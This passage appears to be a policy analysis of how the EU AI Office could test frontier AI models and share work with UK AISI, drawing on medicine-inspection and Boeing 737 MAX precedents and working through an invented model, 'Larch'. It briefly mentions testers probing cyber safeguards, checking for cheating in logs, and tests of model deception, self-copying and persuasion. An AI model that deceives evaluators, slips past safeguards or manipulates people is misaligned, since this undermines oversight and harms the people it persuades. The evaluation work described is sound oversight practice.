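The European Commission intends to use a call for bids to choose who runs the evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and could also warn of risks in biotechnology. Developers could hire the testers to meet their commitments under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office would normally see the reports. The testers could not certify that a model complies with the law. The plan's section on evaluation gives no budget.

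Developers would be free to choose other testers. If OpenAI already works with UK AISI and several private evaluators, it may see little reason to add a new European tester. The AI Office could also appoint the European testers as its experts under Article 92. But a team that had recently helped a company show compliance would hardly be independent enough to investigate that company. The Commission could avoid this conflict by keeping the two kinds of work in separate teams.

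The access blueprint will be guidance for companies that restrict their cyber models. It should explain which European organisations ought to get access, such as public authorities, hospitals or security researchers, and how they must protect that access. It should encourage developers to tell Europeans early about planned restricted releases. It should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or foreign government withdraws access. The blueprint might have made ENISA's long negotiations over Mythos easier, but Anthropic could still have refused access because the blueprint will create no new duties for developers.

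The testing platform is for organisations that want to use AI to defend their networks. ENISA will run it with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. For example, a power company could use a model to look for flaws in a simulated copy of its control system without risking a real blackout. Participants must arrange their own access to the model and pay their own costs. The Commission says that the platform will not evaluate models for compliance with the AI Act, and that doing so would require different skills.

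In July, the Commission was still preparing the call for the evaluation capacity, according to ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA*. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed its advisory forum on the Action Plan, Uuk reports. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have opened the call, published the blueprint or launched the platform.

The blueprint and platform could still be on time, but the schedule for the evaluation capacity is tight. Even if the call opens in January, organisations will need time to bid, and the winner will have to hire testers, secure its computers and negotiate access to models. Useful results before late 2027 seem unlikely. Until then, the AI Office will have to work with its own staff, the Capgemini group and whatever it can learn from other testers.

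### Setting standards for other testers

The AI Office is also developing a way to score external evaluators on their skills and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, and that the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

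The same criteria could help the Office decide how much weight to give a foreign government's test. UK AISI would probably score very well on skill. Its independence would be harder to judge, because the British government funds it but developers can refuse to give it their models.

In January 2027, the Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside testers get access similar to that of a developer's employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long the testers should stay, when a developer may remove material from their report, and whether the report should say if the removal affects its conclusions. Good answers would make private evaluators' reports more useful to the Office. They could also save the Office some work, because it could check how a trusted evaluator reached its conclusions and repeat only the tests it doubted.

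### What advisers and campaigners want

Independent experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), and one of them presented it to the AI Board on 18 November. They consider guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial for Europe and focus mainly on access to foreign models, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. If Europe follows this advice, it will depend on American models for years. That dependence makes it more important to know what the models can do, and gives European governments more to lose from a quarrel with the companies that make them.

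The November open letter accepts more risk of such a quarrel. It calls on the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, with fines or removal from the market. The Commission would then need European testers fairly soon, since it has already sent its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement on 16 November. They would let low-risk uses of AI develop faster but want stronger testing for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to withdraw. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* also says Europe must become better able to evaluate AI systems "independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them".

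That wording is about independence from developers, and UK AISI does not develop frontier models. The advisers also recommend international cooperation. The AI Office could therefore follow their advice and still use British test results, if it had enough expertise to dispute those results.

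## Deciding which tests to repeat and which to share

If the AI Office's small safety team spends a month repeating a British test, it has a month less to examine risks nobody has looked at. To choose well, the Office needs to know how much time and money a second test would take and how likely it is to find something the first one missed.

### What duplication costs

Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. A second institute would cost roughly that much, but repeating a test would cost far less. By CEPA's count, the institute evaluated more than 30 models between its founding in November 2023 and August 2026, or about 11 a year. That works out to about £6 million per model at the current budget, but the real figure must be lower because the budget also pays for research.

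Twelve runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price. The larger expense was building the simulation, which took British researchers five months. A European team could avoid most of that work if UK AISI lent it the simulation.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the staff time developers spend supporting outside tests. Each new tester needs accounts, technical help and answers to questions, and the developer's engineers then have to deal with the findings. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes, but it doesn't estimate the hours or money this would take. The burden is probably real, and heavier for a small company than for OpenAI.

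How much a second test delays a model's launch depends on when it happens. The AI Act doesn't make developers wait for the AI Office's approval, so a European test after launch doesn't delay it, although Europeans are exposed to any danger in the meantime. Before launch, a European test that followed a British one could add four weeks, if it took the 20 working days that the Code of Practice considers appropriate. Running both tests at the same time would add much less.

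| Cost | Best available figure | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | £66 million a year for UK AISI | Reported budget |
| Specialists | More than 100 technical staff at UK AISI | Headcount, with no hours per test |
| Computing | About $2,000 for 12 runs of one cyber test | Calculated from a median price |
| Developers' staff time | None | Assertion |
| Delay to release | Up to four weeks if tests run one after the other | Estimate from the Code of Practice |

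A second test also adds a security risk that is hard to estimate. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that sharing sensitive information more widely gives attackers more targets. An extra team working with safeguards switched off could also have an accident like UK AISI's in July.

### What a second test adds

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each of two testers has a probability p of missing it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that both miss it is p × p. But testers who use similar prompts and tools will tend to miss the same things. The correlation r measures this tendency: it is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. The probability that both miss the danger is then:

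p² + r·p(1−p)

The second term is the covariance, the extra chance of a joint failure from similar mistakes. The table uses p = 0.2. All the inputs are illustrative, since no government tester appears to have published an estimate of p or r.

| Correlation (r) | Both testers miss the danger | Extra dangers the second test finds, per 100 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
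| 1 | 20% | 0 |

The benefit of the second test is (1−r)·p(1−p), so it shrinks towards zero as the two tests become more alike. A different test can therefore add much more than a repeat of the first. For example, UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour produced much less favourable results than OpenAI's.

An exact repeat is still useful if the first team made a technical mistake or got a misleading result by chance. But comparing code and logs, as the teams in the 2024 pilot did, usually takes fewer resources than running everything again, and the original testers can reduce the effect of chance by adding more runs.

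A second team can be useful even if it is less skilled than the first. Suppose UK AISI misses 20% of dangers and an inexperienced European team misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 8% of dangers. That is better than two expert teams that each miss 20% and whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, because both of those teams would miss 12%. The inexperienced team loses this advantage once the correlation between its mistakes and UK AISI's reaches about 0.2, which could easily happen if it learned only from British methods.

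Even a completely different test isn't worth running on every model. If one model in ten has a serious hidden danger, a second test with r = 0 will catch a danger the first missed in 1.6% of models. At the upper limit of £6 million per model, each extra danger found would cost £375 million, or £750 million at r = 0.5. A government might pay that to find a model that helps people make a pathogen, but it would be much harder to justify for a minor fault. Short, narrow tests are far better value.

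### How reliance worked for medicine factories

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully implemented the agreement and amended it in 2017. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration finished accepting the EU countries' inspectors of human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement.

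Much of the work was checking the inspectors. In 2014, the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits of national authorities, which use 78 indicators. The FDA then reviewed each authority's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample inspection reports (FDA, *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement*, 2023). To be considered "capable", an authority needed enough resources, trained inspectors and the power to protect the public from bad medicines, but its procedures didn't have to be identical to the FDA's.

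The two sides also needed a way to share trade secrets. In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share certain secrets from inspections with foreign governments without the company's written consent. Before sharing them, the FDA must certify that the foreign government can protect the information and get its written promise to do so. American and European officials can therefore read each other's inspection reports and question the inspectors about them.

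The FDA and the EU still make their own decisions, so they can take different action over the same factory, and either can send its own inspectors at any time. If their inspectors reach different conclusions, the authorities discuss why. The FDA treats each inspection as a snapshot, so it doesn't assume that one side was wrong.

Early results were encouraging. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reported that the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU since November 2017. The EU had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at the EU's request. Abdoo, then an FDA official, acknowledged that these numbers measure work saved and don't show whether medicines became safer. A committee of the US National Academies had found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work anywhere.

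The agreement has also grown slowly. It still excludes human vaccines and experimental medicines. EU authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India, only since October 2025, and they decide case by case. The FDA still doesn't routinely rely on European inspections when deciding whether to approve a new medicine, though it can use European reports to help decide whether it needs to inspect. The AI Office mostly wants results on new models, so its problem resembles the approval of new medicines, where regulators rely on each other least.

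### How reliance failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

Under a 2011 agreement, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on each other's aircraft tests "to the maximum extent practicable", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021). When EASA examined the 737 MAX before approving it in 2017, it concentrated on features it had been told were new, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between European and American rules.

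Another new feature was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as new or critical. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

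EASA could not have filled this gap just by reading the FAA's files more carefully. The aviation news outlet AIN (2019) reported that an international panel found the FAA itself had inadequate awareness of how MCAS worked. In the two-tester formula, the correlation was close to 1, because EASA depended on an authority that didn't understand the danger either. After the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual and let the aircraft keep flying. EASA published the same order on the same day, so it can hardly have had time for an independent check.

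After the second crash, EASA spent 20 months reviewing the aircraft and ran its own flight tests. It found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, without any command from the pilots. Under existing rules, this risk should have been eliminated during the original certification. When EASA's pilots flew a range of failure scenarios in a simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also banned the aircraft from certain high-precision approaches because its own tests did not fully show that they were safe.

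The international panel, JATR, included representatives of the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) identifies a weakness in the rule for modified aircraft. The rule let Boeing reassess only the parts that had changed and those affected by the changes. This approach worked for separate changes but missed their combined effect. The panel also warned that a complex aircraft can meet every regulation and still be unsafe.

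The failure slowed later cooperation. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in American projects and that EASA would now be more independent, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). He warned that the extra checks would delay approvals, Travel Weekly reported. Two members of Congress asked whether EASA's plans violated the agreement, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021).

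GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2024 that foreign authorities were asking American manufacturers for more data and taking longer to approve their products. Companies and officials blamed reduced trust in the FAA's work, according to AIN's *GAO*. GAO had found in 2022 that European and American certification standards were largely similar, so similar standards hadn't been enough to prevent the failure or preserve trust.

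### Which conditions hold for AI

The two precedents suggest that a regulator can safely rely on a foreign tester if it has checked the tester's competence, can read the evidence, knows what is new about the product and can still run tests itself. The table shows how far these conditions hold for UK AISI's tests.

| Condition | Does it hold for UK AISI? |
|---|---|
| An agreed standard for a good test | No, teams still choose their own prompts, limits and scoring |
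| A European audit of the tester | Not yet, though the Office is developing criteria for evaluators |
| Routine access to full reports | No, the Office would have to ask each time |
| A clear legal way to exchange secrets | Disputed |
| Power to act on a danger | No |
| A full list of what is new in the product | No, UK AISI doesn't learn how companies train their models |
| A European right to test independently | Yes, under Article 92 |
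| A separate European decision | Yes |

UK AISI would not meet the FDA's definition of a capable authority because it cannot act against developers. This matters less for AI than for medicines, because the FDA relies on European authorities to monitor factories and step in when something goes wrong, while the AI Office can step in itself once a model is on sale in Europe. The lack of a list of new features is more worrying, because that is roughly how EASA overlooked MCAS.

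CAISI meets fewer of the conditions because it is secretive and has ties to the White House. Auditors could determine whether its testers are competent, but they would learn little about what happens to the findings after the tests.

AI models change much faster than factories. The FDA spent five years checking European inspectors, and the inspectors' reports remained useful because most factories make similar medicines in similar ways from one year to the next. If the AI Office spent five years auditing UK AISI, many of the methods it checked first would be obsolete by the end. The AI Office would do better to audit one kind of test at a time and repeat each audit often.

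### Ways to share the work

Thurnherr and colleagues divide relations between the AI Office and UK AISI into four levels. In collaboration, staff from both bodies work on a problem together. In coordination, each body adjusts its own work to fit the other's. In communication, they exchange information without expecting each other to change anything, and in separation, they work independently. Thurnherr and colleagues want officials to choose a level for each task, since two bodies can compare their cyber methods without sharing their results on bioweapons.

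Shared methods are the easiest place to start because they needn't involve any secrets. The two bodies could agree to report the same details about every test, including the token limit, the number of runs and how they counted refusals. They should be more careful about sharing prompts and attack strategies. If both teams use the same ones, their results will be easier to compare, but the teams will also miss the same dangers.

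European staff can learn a lot from joint tests, but only if they help design them. Adan and colleagues found that in the network's three joint exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, the AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the model and the lead on at least one part of the work. The AI Office could, for instance, lead on safeguards in European languages, where it has the most reason to develop expertise.

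Sending observers would cost less than running a joint test. A few AI Office specialists could watch UK AISI test a model, as FDA staff watched European audits, and see how hard the testers try to draw out an ability before concluding that the model lacks it. They could start with a model already on sale, which would make it easier for the developer to agree. What they learned would help the Office judge later British reports on other models.

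Exchanging unpublished results would help the Office most with its next decision, although it would require solving the confidentiality problems. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that two teams could interpret the same results separately when the methods are uncertain. European staff could draw their own conclusion from the British logs before seeing the British one, then compare the two. This could catch cheating or a scoring mistake without anyone running the model again, but it would miss any danger that never appeared in the logs.

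Under the medicines agreement, the FDA and the EU also sometimes inspect a factory at the other's request. The AI Office could similarly ask UK AISI to add 20 prompts in Polish to a safeguard test it was already planning. UK AISI would want something in return, such as results from tests in languages its own staff don't speak.

Full recognition makes sense only for a narrow group of tests. Tests of unreleased models are too sensitive. A standard question set run on a downloadable model is more suitable, and European staff could check the score by repeating a sample of the questions. The Office needs these results less, but they would let both sides try recognition at low risk.

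The two bodies could also specialise. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that UK AISI might lead on new methods and frontier capabilities while the AI Office standardises evaluations and supports private testers. They warn that this would be unfair to one side if the other's results were useful only at home, as a study of British voters might be. Private testers can specialise too, and CEPA names METR for tests of whether models can copy themselves and Apollo Research for tests of deception. European regulators could therefore get a second opinion from a private tester that is independent of UK AISI, even if that tester isn't European.

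### A worked decision

Suppose an American company starts selling a model called Larch in Europe. Larch, its test results and the AI Office's resources here are invented. UK AISI tested a checkpoint of Larch three weeks before release and has published its findings. The Office has 100 working days of specialists' time to spend on the model.

Before assigning anyone, the Office should use Article 91 to ask the company for a list of everything that changed between the tested checkpoint and the version on sale, and between the company's previous model and Larch. The list should include changes the company considers unimportant, because these can still affect safety. Boeing's MCAS began as a relatively harmless system and became more dangerous when engineers adapted it for a different purpose.

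| Risk | British result | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Larch took over a simulated network in 8 of 10 runs, with safeguards off | Accept the capability result, test the safeguards | 15 |
| Biological | Larch gave novices no measurable help | Check the evidence, then run a different test | 25 |
| Manipulation | Larch changed British participants' opinions | Repeat in two other languages | 25 |
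| Fundamental rights | None | Run a new European test | 35 |

The Office should accept the cyber result because the testers found a danger. The 95% Wilson interval for 8 successes in 10 runs is about 49% to 94%, and even the bottom of that range is alarming, so further runs wouldn't change the decision. The Office doesn't know whether European customers can use this ability. Its specialists should spend their 15 days trying to get past the safeguards on the version for sale, in English and at least two other languages. If they succeed and the Office wants to demand better safeguards, these tests will need to be part of a formal evaluation under Article 92.

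Because the biological result is reassuring, the Office should trust it less than it would an alarming one. Two specialists could spend five days each reading the logs, checking especially how much help the novices got in using Larch and whether the model refused to answer. The Office should spend the remaining 15 days on a test that could go wrong in different ways from the British study. If customers can fine-tune Larch, for example, the testers could fine-tune it too. Repeating the British study with new volunteers would cost more and probably miss the same things.

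If UK AISI and the company refused to share the logs, the Office would have only a summary as evidence that Larch is safe. It should then run its own biological test from the beginning and take the extra time from the manipulation study. A mistake about a pathogen could kill many more people than one about manipulation, and the British persuasion result already gives the Office enough reason to ask what the company is doing about manipulation.

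For manipulation, the Office should repeat the British study in other languages and with different political questions, since these changes make it a materially different test. It could reuse the public code from UK AISI's persuasion study and recruit participants in, say, Poland and Portugal. The 25 days cover only the specialists' time, and the Office would also have to pay the participants. If the model persuades Poles about as well as it persuades Britons, the Office can rely more on British persuasion results next time.

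Fundamental rights tests get the most time because there is no foreign result to use. The Office could ask Larch to sort job applications identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups. It would need about 1,560 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 45%. The model can process these quickly, so most of the 35 days would go to writing realistic applications in several languages and checking that people associate the names with the intended ethnic groups.

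The plan gives 60 of the 100 days to manipulation and rights, and a critic could fairly say that this leaves too little time for the risks that could kill the most people. The plan divides the time this way because UK AISI has already done months of work on cyber and biological risks. Without any British results, the Office should give most of its time to those two, and might have to rely on the company's own evidence for the others until it had more staff.

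The Office would also have to decide how long to rely on the British results as the company updated Larch. Each update might be too small to justify a new test, just as each change to the 737 could look manageable on its own. The Office should therefore compare every new version with the checkpoint that UK AISI tested, and order new tests once the total difference is large.
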